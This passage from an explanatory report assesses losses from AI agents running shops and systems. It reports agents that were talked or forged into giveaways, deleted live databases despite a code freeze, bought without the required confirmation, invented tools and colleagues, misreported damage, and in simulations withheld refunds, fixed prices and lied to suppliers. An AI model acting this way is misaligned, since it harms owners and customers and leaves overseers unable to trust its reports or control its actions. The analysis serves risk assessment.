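The second version used Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a manager agent, and could place small orders without approval. It resisted price cuts for a while. Then one of the same journalists produced forged company documents, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended all profit-making. The shop agent warned its manager that the documents looked fabricated, but the manager eventually accepted them and everything became free again. The Wall Street Journal gives no separate cost for the second giveaway.

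### Losses with and without supervision

The incidents differ enormously in size, and ranking them by what the shop could have lost gives a different order from ranking them by what it actually lost.

| Mistake | Possible loss | For comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cubes sold below cost | About $150 to $170 | 17% of the shop's net worth | Realised |
| False claim of a promised discount | $200 | A fifth of the shop's starting money | Realised |
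| Newsroom giveaways | Over $1,000 | The whole starting balance | Realised, less any refund on the PlayStation |
| Store credit at $1 for $50 | $49,000 | 3.5 times the total sales of seven machines | Cancelled |
| All Happy Hour orders | About $493,000, by the agent's estimate | 35 times the same sales | Cancelled |
| MacBooks at $5 | Nearly the full price of each laptop | About 15 laptops would equal the same sales | Stopped by an approval step |
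| Onion price contract | $60 at the top of the quoted price range, with no upper limit | Contract value of $260 | Cancelled after an employee's warning |

The largest realised loss was a little over $1,000, probably because these shops had only about that much money. A shop with $1,000 cannot buy a truck, whatever its agent has promised, so the realised losses partly reflect how little money the owners put at risk. If the agents had had a corporate credit card, the same decisions could have cost much more. The cancelled losses are therefore more relevant than the realised ones to an owner planning to give an agent a larger budget.

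An unsupervised agent would not necessarily have lost the cancelled amounts. A supplier would have wanted payment before delivering the Cybertruck, and the agent could not have paid. The customer could then have demanded the truck or compensation, but a court might refuse to enforce a $1 sale that was so obviously a mistake, which could reduce the loss to almost nothing. The laptops are more worrying because a shop could afford to buy one or two of them, and the buyer could disappear after collecting them.

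Formal approval steps also provided only part of the protection. The final purchasing step stopped the laptops, and the review of emails stopped the enquiry about algorithms. But the onion contract and the job offer ended because a colleague happened to speak up, and the Happy Hour ended after someone asked the agent about its finances. Andon Labs found that reminders of the profit goal from staff or well-meaning customers helped to counter the constant requests for favours. It also reports that no agent made a meaningful profit, even though its team regularly intervened.

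### Playful testers and real fraudsters

Customers and colleagues sometimes rescued the agents but also caused most of the trouble. Anthropic concedes that its employees are "not entirely typical customers", since they tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. People usually made several such attempts a day on each of Andon Labs' deployments. The company welcomed this as free safety testing but accepted that it might "sacrifice some realism". Conditions in the newsroom were even harsher, because Anthropic had invited the journalists specifically to put the agent under pressure. The model there also had fewer built-in safeguards than the public versions of Claude.

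How often an agent loses money depends on how often people try to trick it. Suppose it gives in to one serious attempt in 60. In an office where testers make two attempts a day, it will suffer a loss about once a month. In a neighbourhood shop where someone tries once every two months, it will suffer one about every ten years. The number of losses per month measured in the office would be 120 times too high for the shop, even though the agent is equally easy to trick in both places.

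However, some customers of ordinary shops have stronger motives to cheat the agent. The journalist who sent more than 140 messages stood to gain some free snacks and a good story. Someone who could get several thousand dollars' worth of laptops the same way would have more reason to persist, and would choose the most expensive goods the agent could order. Office testers boast about their successes in a shared chat that the shop's supervisors can read, whereas a fraudster would keep quiet and come back. The rate of attempts in an ordinary shop might therefore start low and then rise sharply.

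Some of the errors occurred without a tester provoking them. The customers who bought cubes wanted cubes, and nobody persuaded the agent to send payments to an account that did not exist. At the Stockholm café, which serves the public, Landymore reports needless orders, such as 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, but no large giveaways. This fits the view that giveaways depend heavily on who the customers are, while errors in pricing and ordering occur anywhere. But this is only one café, and its customers mostly deal with human baristas, who have no reason to give away the stock.

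Anthropic says the shop's results also improved partly because its employees eventually grew tired of pressing the agent for discounts. An office shop can therefore become more profitable even if its agent is no harder to trick. The newsroom trial supports this reading, since an agent with the same model and a similar manager gave everything away to people who were new to testing it.

On balance, because the testers were playful, these trials are a poor guide to how often an ordinary shop would suffer a rare large loss, but a reasonable guide to how large one could be. The testers obtained the $50,000 of credit and the free stock by asking in a chat, sometimes with a false story or a forged document. Members of the public can do the same without breaking into any computer system.

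### The missing transaction counts

Failure rates can't be calculated for these trials because no company has published both the number of failures and the number of opportunities to fail. Anthropic's accounts chart profit and the best-selling products but don't give the total number of transactions. Andon Labs gives total sales in dollars and describes selected incidents as examples, so there may have been others. Companies also choose which incidents to publicize, and they are more likely to publicize a $1 truck than a slightly underpriced order of drinks.

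The $14,000 in sales can only roughly illustrate the failure rate, which depends on the average sale price. If the average sale at the seven machines was $5, they made 2,800 sales. Counting the Happy Hour and the MacBooks as two failures gives a rate of one in 1,400 sales. The rate is one in 2,800 if the average sale was $2.50, and one in 700 if it was $10. All three are worse than the break-even rate of one in 3,000 for the imaginary shop with a $2 margin and a $6,000 loss. They are also 80 to 330 times worse than the one in 234,000 that the shop needed for a 95% chance of lasting a year.

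These rates include losses that people prevented, and they come from sites where somebody tried to trick the agent almost every day, so they would overstate the risk for a quiet shop. But they suggest that when people tried to trick them this often, the agents of 2025 were not close to reliable enough for an owner with a small reserve.

It may also be better to count requests than sales, because the agent made its worst decisions in conversation, often before any sale took place. One long conversation can contain more than a hundred chances to give in. A count of requests would include the bad deals the agent refused. The newsroom agent, for example, firmly refused to buy a PlayStation before it bought one, and a record of purchases would leave out those refusals.

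Such evidence accumulates slowly at small shops. The Stockholm café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, according to Tuutti. At ten a day, it would take nearly three years to reach 10,000 sales, and an agent that failed once in 10,000 sales would still have about a 37% chance of not having failed by then. A year without failures at a shop this size would be encouraging, but it would not be enough to distinguish a good agent from one that is likely to ruin a busier business. Better data probably exist, since Slashdot reports that screens in Andon Market display the shop's sales to the dollar. Andon Labs could publish the number of sales and customer requests at each site, along with every order that a person refused or an agent later cancelled.

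## What has happened when agents could move money or change records directly?

In the office shops, a person usually had to complete a purchase before any money was spent. Other owners have given agents a cryptocurrency wallet, a saved credit card or access to a company's live database, so the agents' mistakes took effect at once. Some of these agents acted without asking, despite instructions to ask first.

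### A $300 tip that became $441,000

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, set up an agent called Lobstar Wilde as a personal experiment. He gave it a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency, an account on the social network X and the ability to trade. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent's goal was to turn the money into $1 million, and Pash told it to make no mistakes.

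Strangers soon created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose value comes mostly from jokes and attention, in the agent's name and gave its wallet 5% of all the coins. The agent began to tip people who begged it for money on X, buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the coin for each person. On 22 February someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of the coin, checked its balance and sent all of it, some 52 million coins. A software crash had wiped the 5% gift from its working memory, so it mistook the whole balance for the coins it had just bought.

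Published figures for the loss differ by a factor of ten. Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, puts it at roughly $450,000. SolanaFloor values the coins at about $441,000 at the market price at the time. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) gives a quarter of a million dollars, a figure that comes from the agent itself. The recipient sold the coins within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got only around $40,000, probably because too few people were buying at the quoted price.

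The best figure for the coins' market value is $441,000, but the $40,000 the recipient sold them for is a better measure of how serious the mistake was. Pash might have raised more by selling slowly, but he could not have sold 5% of all the coins quickly for much more than the recipient did. The $40,000 was still 80% of the money he had put in.

Pash did not end up poorer, because news of the mistake set off a wave of trading in the coin, which paid fees into the agent's wallet. By the end of the day, the wallet held over $300,000. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, but Pash's detailed technical explanation makes a genuine error more likely. The rebound is no guide for other businesses, because a shop that sent its bank balance to a customer could not expect onlookers to replace the money.

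The begging story may well have been false, but whoever told it was trying to get only $320. A fraud check would have treated this as a small decision, but the agent made it a large one by misreading its own balance. Ordinary investors can now take a similar risk, since several brokers and exchanges introduced trading agents in 2026. Finder reviewed the terms of five such platforms and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer.

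### Two deleted databases

An agent can also do serious damage without spending anything, by destroying records that the business needs. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database of business executives, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

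The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. According to Fortune (2025), he then recovered it manually, but a news report reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund, and announced that Replit would keep development databases separate from live ones. None of these accounts gives the cost of the damage, which was probably small once the data was back.

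A similar deletion in April 2026 affected a working business, PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it met a problem with a login credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and did so with an access key it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the company's live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

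The backups appeared to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers came to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote his account a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when the hosting company, Railway, could not yet tell him whether it could recover anything. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab later reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had restored all the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported the recovery. The harm was therefore limited to a few days of disruption, some emergency work and any goodwill PocketOS lost with its customers. If Railway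 had failed to recover the data, PocketOS, a small company, would have permanently lost three months of records that its customers relied on to trade.

The two companies disagree about why the agent had so much power. Crane says that he created the key only to manage web addresses and that Railway did not warn him the key could also delete live data. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered keys with narrower permissions, but concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. In both accounts, the owner did not know what the agent could do. A business that estimates its largest possible loss from the permissions it meant to grant may therefore underestimate that loss.

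### Approval steps that an agent can skip

The smallest of these losses was a $31.43 charge for a carton of eggs. In early 2025, a Washington Post columnist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. His column, *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), recounts that he walked away from the computer and then got an alert from his credit card app. Operator had bought eggs through the delivery service Instacart for $13.19, plus fees and a tip. The column does not mention a refund.

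Operator was supposed to ask the user before any purchase. OpenAI acknowledged that it had fallen short of its own safeguards and said it was looking into why the agent occasionally failed to ask. Lemkin's instruction to show every change and the rules against destructive commands in Crane's project had the same weakness, since all three safeguards relied on the agent to recognise a risky action and stop before taking it. At Andon Labs' vending machines, by contrast, a person made the purchase, so an agent that failed to ask could not complete one.

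An approval step can fail if it relies on the agent to ask for approval. In tests for OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent asked for confirmation 92% of the time on 607 tasks that called for it, across 20 categories. After moving Operator to a newer model in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported 94% on the same test, and 100% for financial transactions.

That perfect score is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence if more of the tasks involved money. If 30 did, which is the average for one category, an agent that skipped one confirmation in 20 would have had about a 21% chance of a perfect score. The two safeguards may also fail together, because an agent that wrongly treats a purchase as requested is more likely both to make it and to skip asking for confirmation.

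### The Binance theft

By far the largest recent loss involving an AI system in some way is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. Binance says the hackers used an internal AI tool, among other means, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

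People planned this attack and ran it over several months, and taking over the AI tool was one step among many, so it would be misleading to count it as a $6.3 billion mistake by an AI agent. A security expert quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* said that the company's own AI tools became part of the hack, but the attackers also relied on fake job interviews. The published accounts do not establish whether the attackers would have found another way in without the tool or failed. The case is still relevant to an owner because an agent with access to a company's systems gives criminals one more thing to attack, and the resulting loss can far exceed what the agent had permission to spend.

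Binance appears able to absorb the loss. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that Binance had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October. This protected customers but didn't recover the stolen assets. According to AiSeek's *Binance says about $6.3 billion was stolen in the largest crypto hack* (2026), Binance said that $2.85 billion, about 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted.

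Outsiders can also bear the cost of what agents do. California is suing OpenAI because 700 OpenAI agents allegedly attacked the AI company Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) points out that the hacked company pays for the cleanup in such a case. The agents were being tested and were not running a business.

### Size, speed and the chance to step in

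| Case | Loss or damage | Relative to the business | Time to step in | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto transfer | $441,000 at market price, about $40,000 on resale | Nearly nine times the starting money, or 80% of it | None once the coins had gone | No return of the coins reported, but trading fees more than made up for them |
| Replit deletion | A database of executives | The app's whole live database | Not reported | The data |
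| PocketOS deletion | Three months of records, over 30 hours of disruption | The company's whole live database | Nine seconds | The data, some days later |
| Operator purchase | $31.43 | Trivial | A few minutes, for someone watching | No refund mentioned |
| Binance theft | About $6.3 billion | Survivable | Months | $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted |

The dollar amounts are a poor measure of how dangerous each case was. Binance's loss was more than 100,000 times what the recipient of Pash's coins got for them, but Binance could replace most of the missing assets within days. PocketOS lost no cash directly, but it came closer to a loss it might not have survived. It avoided that loss because of a backup that its founder had not known he could use.

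Watching the agent as it acted would have helped only with the egg purchase, where the columnist could have seen Operator's browser and stopped it at the checkout. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is too little time for anyone to read a command, understand it and cancel it, and Pash found out about the transfer when people on X began to contact him. In those two cases, a person could have prevented the loss only by restricting the agent beforehand or by having a way to undo the action afterwards. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions of the kind that hit PocketOS. It already delayed deletions made through its website, but not those made by the route the agent used.

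The agents also misreported the damage, which is a problem for an owner who relies on their reports. Operator gave the price of the eggs as $19.68, which was 37% too low. Pash's agent put its loss at a quarter of a million dollars, which matches neither the market price nor the resale value. According to Tom's Hardware, Replit's agent said that it had destroyed months of work, although Lemkin had been working with it for only nine days. It also said, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered. If Lemkin had believed it and started again, the false report would have done him more harm than the deletion did. Bank statements and the hosting company's records are safer sources than the agent's summary.

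### Why incident lists give no failure rate

Like the shop trials, these cases show how much an agent can lose but not how often, because successful transactions are rarely reported and nobody knows how many there were. Five publicly known failures would mean a known failure rate of one in 20,000 if agents with similar powers had carried out 100,000 transactions, but one in 20 million if they had carried out 100 million.

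The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample of the failures. The egg purchase is listed in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, based on a single report. That report exists because the customer was a newspaper columnist. Lemkin posted screenshots to his followers, Pash ran his agent in public, and Crane invited reporters to contact him. A wholesaler whose agent overpaid a supplier by $20,000 would have good reason to tell nobody. The true number of failures is certainly higher than the published number, but no one knows by how much.

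If large mistakes are more likely to become public than small ones, a list of public cases will also overstate the average loss. Suppose agents make 1,000 mistakes costing $100 each and ten costing $40,000 each. If 1% of the small ones and half of the large ones become public, the list will contain ten small mistakes and five large ones. The average loss on the list is $13,400, while the average across all the mistakes is about $495. The list is reliable evidence that a $40,000 mistake can happen, but a reserve or insurance premium based on its average would be about 27 times too high.

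Early reports can further distort how severe an incident seems. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes "significant data loss", which was accurate only until Railway restored the data. The monitor's entry for Pash's agent, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), puts the loss at $441,000, about eleven times what the coins sold for.

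Before releasing Operator, OpenAI ran the agent without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. The agent made 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes, and the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that having the agent ask users for confirmation cut the risk by about 90%, which would reduce the more serious errors to roughly one in 200 tasks.

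Only one of those five errors, a wrong item in a food delivery, involved a purchase, and none was nearly large enough to close a business. The test was also too small to provide much evidence about rare large losses. An agent that made a ruinous mistake once in 10,000 tasks would have had a 99% chance of completing all 100 tasks without one.

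## Why do capable agents make such large mistakes?

The agents that promised a pickup truck for $1 could also compare suppliers, draft contracts and multiply correctly. Knowing the cause of a mistake helps predict whether it will happen again and what would prevent it. Anthropic and Andon Labs point to how developers train the models, lost information, invented facts and a poor sense of scale. Their evidence comes mostly from reading what the agents wrote, which is less convincing than experiments that change one thing at a time.

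### Training to be helpful

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer an assistant that gives them what they ask for. In a shop, the person asking is usually a customer who wants to pay less. Anthropic suspects that this training caused many of its shop's problems by leading the agent to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs calls all its 2025 agents very sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. They gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly forbade them.

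In the Latent Space podcast interview *Reality*, Petersson contrasts the agent with an entrepreneur. A shopkeeper who gets an unusual request might stock the item if five other people also want it, but the agent simply ordered it.

The manager agent in the second phase of Project Vend was a rough test of whether instructions could overcome this habit. Andon Labs told it to put profit first. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it refused more than 100. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so these replaced some of the discounts and free items. Petersson guesses that both agents were still helpful assistants underneath, and that hours of talking to each other brought this out.

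The agent quoted prices for the metal cubes without knowing its costs. A greedy agent that did the same could also have lost money, so helpfulness does not explain this loss very well. The shop's pricing improved once the agent could see its costs, but Anthropic switched to newer models in the same phase, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

Another possible explanation for the Happy Hour is that the agent was less eager to please than easily led, and pursued whatever goal the latest messages emphasised. A customer had asked it to include a trust score and a business score in every message, and Andon Labs noticed that it seemed to prioritise these scores over profit. It gave the man who was buying $50,000 of credit ten out of ten for both. Being easily led would also explain why reminders about profit helped.

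### Lost context

A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A long-running business produces far more text than that. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year, a full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. When the window fills, the software around the model either drops the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary (compaction). If the summary leaves out a customer's deposit, the agent will carry on as if the customer had never paid.

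Andon Labs says its agents gave customers false information about special orders partly because they lacked context. The clearest expensive example is Pash's trading agent, which lost its record of the 5% gift in a crash and then gave the coins away. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 used about five times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on reasoning when run on a setting that allows longer reasoning. This caused more than twice as many compactions, which the post suggests made the model forget things sooner. An agent that thinks longer about each decision may therefore be worse at remembering what it has already promised.

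Information can also arrive too late. Axel Backlund of Andon Labs told Latent Space that the manager agent once ordered the shop agent not to buy an item because the manager would buy it. The shop agent had already begun the checkout and did not read the message until it had placed the order. If the item were expensive, a small shop could be left with a duplicate order it could not afford.

However, forgetting does not explain the largest mistakes in the offices. The customer who wanted $50,000 of credit corrected the agent's sum. The agent then worked out that it was selling him the credit for $1,000 and called this an "incredible business investment". The last few messages contained everything it needed to refuse. Forgetting explains broken promises and misread balances better than it explains giveaways.

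### Invented tools and colleagues

Agents sometimes make up information they don't have. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee that it used a private script to fill a shopping cart on Amazon, leaving a person to press the final button. The script did not exist, but when the employee asked for its name and inputs, the agent gave a name and five inputs. The employee then warned that Andon Labs might replace the agent or shut it down for lying. The agent offered to stop using the script but did not admit to making it up.

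Another agent, using OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, claimed that a pricing team checked its prices. When asked who was on the team, it gave four names. In its written reasoning, it had noted that it had no real names and chosen generic ones. The agent that invented the safety inspection report also noted in its reasoning that it could not send email, then told the employee it had emailed him the report.

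None of these inventions cost much by itself, but they could lead an owner to remove a real safeguard. The agent with the imaginary pricing team said that at least two team members reviewed every price change. Nobody was checking prices, but an owner who believed the agent might see no need for another check.

Andon Labs reports that nearly all the deception it found consisted of inventing something to please a customer. If so, invention is partly a result of training for helpfulness and not a separate cause of mistakes. But customer pressure is not always necessary. Nobody is known to have pushed the office shop's agent into naming a payment account that did not exist, or Andon Market's agent into describing a tea it did not sell.

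Lies are also hard to distinguish from lapses of memory. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. This rule probably misses some lies, but it avoids treating every wrong price as dishonest. The distinction matters to an owner because better records can correct a lapse of memory but may not help when an agent lies, since it may already have the right figure.

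### No sense of scale

Andon Labs argues that no human running a snack machine would offer a truck on a $1 Happy Hour menu, and that its agents often had a poor idea of what was reasonable for a business their size. By the agent's own estimate, the goods on that menu would have cost about 12,000 times what customers were paying.

The same weakness appeared when no money was involved. According to Latent Space, during an office poll to name the manager agent, one man convinced the shop agent that Apple's chief executive had agreed to count every Apple employee as a supporter of the name the man had suggested, and the agent added 164,000 votes.

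Agents can also exaggerate small problems. When some refunds had been waiting on Andon Labs staff for a little over half an hour, a manager agent wrote about a "nuclear payment apocalypse". Andon Labs found that such language could build up until agents stopped using their tools efficiently. Exaggeration would also make an agent's warnings less useful, because an owner who receives an urgent alert about every late refund may ignore the one about half a million dollars of unpaid stock.

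Yet the Happy Hour agent recognised that it faced bankruptcy once someone asked about its finances. This suggests that it could compare costs with revenue but failed to do so before agreeing to the deals. That would be easier for an owner to fix than a lack of ability, because ordinary software can check every order against its cost and the shop's balance without relying on the agent.

### Why fraud is different from accident

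The survival calculations for the shop with the $2 margin assumed a fixed failure rate, such as one in 10,000 sales. This is reasonable for accidents, because an agent that occasionally misreads a supplier's price will do so about as often whether or not anyone benefits. But a fraudster chooses when to try, what to ask for and whether to try again, so the failure rate may not stay fixed when someone is trying to cheat the agent.

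Suppose that a trick works on the agent once in every 60 attempts and that each attempt costs the fraudster $5 in time and risk. If s is the chance of success, c is the cost of an attempt and V is the value of the prize, an attempt is worthwhile on average when

V > c / s

Here c / s is $5 × 60, or $300, so a $50 gift card is not worth the trouble. Trying for $4,000 worth of laptops is worthwhile, because each attempt brings in an average of $67 for $5 of effort. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once.

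An owner who raises the largest order the agent can place from $200 to $4,000 increases the possible loss twentyfold, and may also increase the number of serious attempts from almost none to dozens a month. The failure rate rises with the money at stake, so a good record with $200 orders is weak evidence of how the same agent would handle $4,000 ones.

Suppose a better model falls for the trick only once in 600 attempts. The threshold rises to $3,000, so smaller frauds no longer pay and might stop. An attempt to get the $4,000 laptops still brings in slightly more than it costs, on average. Making each attempt ten times as expensive, perhaps by asking for proof of identity, raises the threshold as much as making the agent ten times harder to fool.

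Real fraudsters do not calculate this neatly, and most customers would not steal laptops however easy it was. The calculation also treats each attempt as independent. An agent that remembers earlier attempts may become suspicious, but a fraudster also learns from failure. Suppose that only one of 1,000 possible stories fools the agent, and that it works every time. A tester who picks stories at random will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, but a fraudster who has found that story will succeed whenever they use it, until the owner notices.

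Anthropic says the office testers stopped pressing for discounts largely because they had moved on to other tricks. A test that keeps repeating old tricks can therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

### Agents that refuse refunds and fix prices

Many newer models treat the simulated customers in Vending-Bench badly, which is surprising if training for helpfulness makes agents too generous. An agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for its machine. Under its instructions, profit is the primary goal and the agent will be "judged solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

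TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a simulated customer for an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6: this AI just passed the vending machine test* reports that the agent credited its "refund avoidance" strategy with saving hundreds of dollars. In the Arena, it agreed with a rival to charge $3 for bottled water. It also raised its Kit Kat price by 75% when another machine ran out, which is ruthless but normally lawful.

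In July, Claude Opus 5 competed against Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while Sol paid $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and tokens by ignoring customers' emails, since there was no clear penalty. It also noted that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later moved towards fixing them anyway.

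The agents also broke agreements with one another. Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. The agents could report problems to a management address, but every report got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

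These results weaken the simplest version of the helpfulness explanation, that agents cannot refuse a customer. They fit better with the idea that agents concentrate on the most prominent goal, which is often a customer's request in an office chat and the bank balance in Vending-Bench. Instructions cannot fully explain the difference, since Anthropic also told its office agent to make a profit and warned it about bankruptcy. The models also differed, and Petersson told Latent Space that recent training methods have made models less like assistants. Testing the same 2026 model in both the simulation and a busy office chat would help to separate these explanations.

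Models also behave differently under the same instructions. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it still refused refunds and lied to suppliers. In one run it paid $1.35 for a soda, told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and got that supplier to match the false price. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. GPT-6 Astra never lied and still finished with the highest average balance, so an agent does not need to deceive anyone to do well in the simulation.

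Opus 5's conduct also shows the risk of relying on general assurances. *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as Anthropic's most aligned model, meaning the one whose behaviour best matches what its developer intends. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. An owner cannot assume that a newer model will behave better in competition with other shops.

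The strongest reason for caution about all these results is that the models may have known nobody would be hurt. TechRadar says Opus 4.6 indicated that it knew it was in a simulation. According to Vending Times, Petersson thinks it is unclear whether models recognise when they are in one, and is concerned about agents managing real money for that reason. A model that cheats in a simulation might not cheat real customers, just as an honest person may bluff in a board game but not cheat customers at work. But an agent that behaves well only when it believes the customers are real could still mistake a real shop for a test and behave badly there.

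In a real shop, such conduct could replace one kind of rare large loss with another. Opus 5 spent about $108 less on refunds per simulated year than Sol did. If withholding refunds in a real shop led to a $6,000 legal bill more often than once in 56 years, it would cost more than it saved. A price-fixing case could cost far more, since price-fixing is a crime in the United States. Until a claim arrived, the accounts would show only slightly higher profits, so an owner who had just stopped an agent from giving things away might think the fix had worked. This delay does not arise in Vending-Bench, because the score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

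### Causes that better tools can remove

Tools help most when the agent lacks a fact, such as the purchase price of the metal cubes. Identifying customers by a unique account number instead of a display name would have stopped the copied staff profile from working. A fraudster would then have to steal the account itself, which is harder.

Anthropic found that forcing the agent to follow procedures was among the most useful changes it made. When someone requested a new product, the agent had to check the price and delivery time before replying. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Software that refuses any sale below cost can also compensate for an agent's poor sense of scale. Such checks work less well when the price looks normal but the terms are dangerous. A check on order size would probably have let the onion contract through, because its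 face value was only $260.

Lost context is partly fixable. A database of orders and promises survives when the context window fills up, but it only helps if the agent writes everything down and looks it up again. Pash's agent misunderstood its balance, and a record of where the coins had come from would have helped it more than checking the number again.

Made-up claims are harder to prevent, but an owner can make them less dangerous by checking them against bank records and system logs. If an agent says it used a tool that doesn't exist, the log of its tool use won't list that tool, as long as the agent has no permission to edit the log.

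Better tools do the least to fix an agent's willingness to be persuaded, because more information does not help if the agent already has the relevant facts and a customer talks it out of acting on them. In the newsroom, the shop agent noticed that the board documents looked fabricated, but its manager accepted them anyway. Anthropic says its own manager agent shared many of the shop agent's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

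Better tools would not stop an agent from withholding refunds either, because the agent already knows that the customer is owed money. Clear rules of conduct might help. TechRepublic cites a separate benchmark in which telling models not to coerce others reduced their worst behaviour. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that a new version of a model can be far less likely to collude, but Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers.

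## Can a bad deal made by an agent be undone?

When the imaginary shop's agent sold ten laptops for $100 each, the cost of the mistake depended on when the owner noticed it. Before the agent ordered the laptops, the owner could have apologised and returned the customer's $1,000, and would have lost only some goodwill and perhaps a card fee. After delivery, the shop was $4,000 poorer. Cancelling early avoids that loss only if the law allows it. If the sale was binding, the customer can claim the difference between the agreed price and what the laptops cost elsewhere, which is also $4,000.

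Undoing bad deals can help a business as much as using a more reliable agent. For the shop with a $2 margin and a $3,000 reserve, undoing nine bad deals out of ten would raise the chance of lasting a year from 30% to 89%, the same increase it would get from an agent that failed a tenth as often. To undo a deal, the owner needs both a legal right to cancel it and a practical way to recover whatever the shop has already handed over.

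### When an agent's deal binds the business

A business cannot escape a contract just because no person saw it. In the United States, the main rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that states adopt. Section 14, published in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. It also allows an electronic agent to form a contract with a person. The reasoning is that the owner's intention comes from setting up and using the machine, so nobody has to intend each sale.

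The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that purchases by AI shopping agents can be valid under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which it says 49 states have adopted. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* identifies New York as the exception and adds that a federal law on electronic signatures and the Uniform Commercial Code also apply to such deals.

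Under the Act, a customer who accidentally orders 1,000 items instead of 100 can cancel if the shop's agent gave no opportunity to correct the error. The customer must also report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. A shop whose agent makes the same error has no equivalent right and must usually rely on the general law of mistake.

Despite its name, an AI agent is probably not an agent in the legal sense, which means someone who acts on another's behalf and under their control. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) endorses the legal scholar Deborah DeMott's view that an AI agent is a tool created by a developer and deployed by a user. Its being a tool does not free the user from the deals it makes. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (McDermott, 2024) repeats an example from the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American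 law, in which an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from a shop. When the dog starts making trips that the owner did not authorise, the owner still has to pay for the beer.

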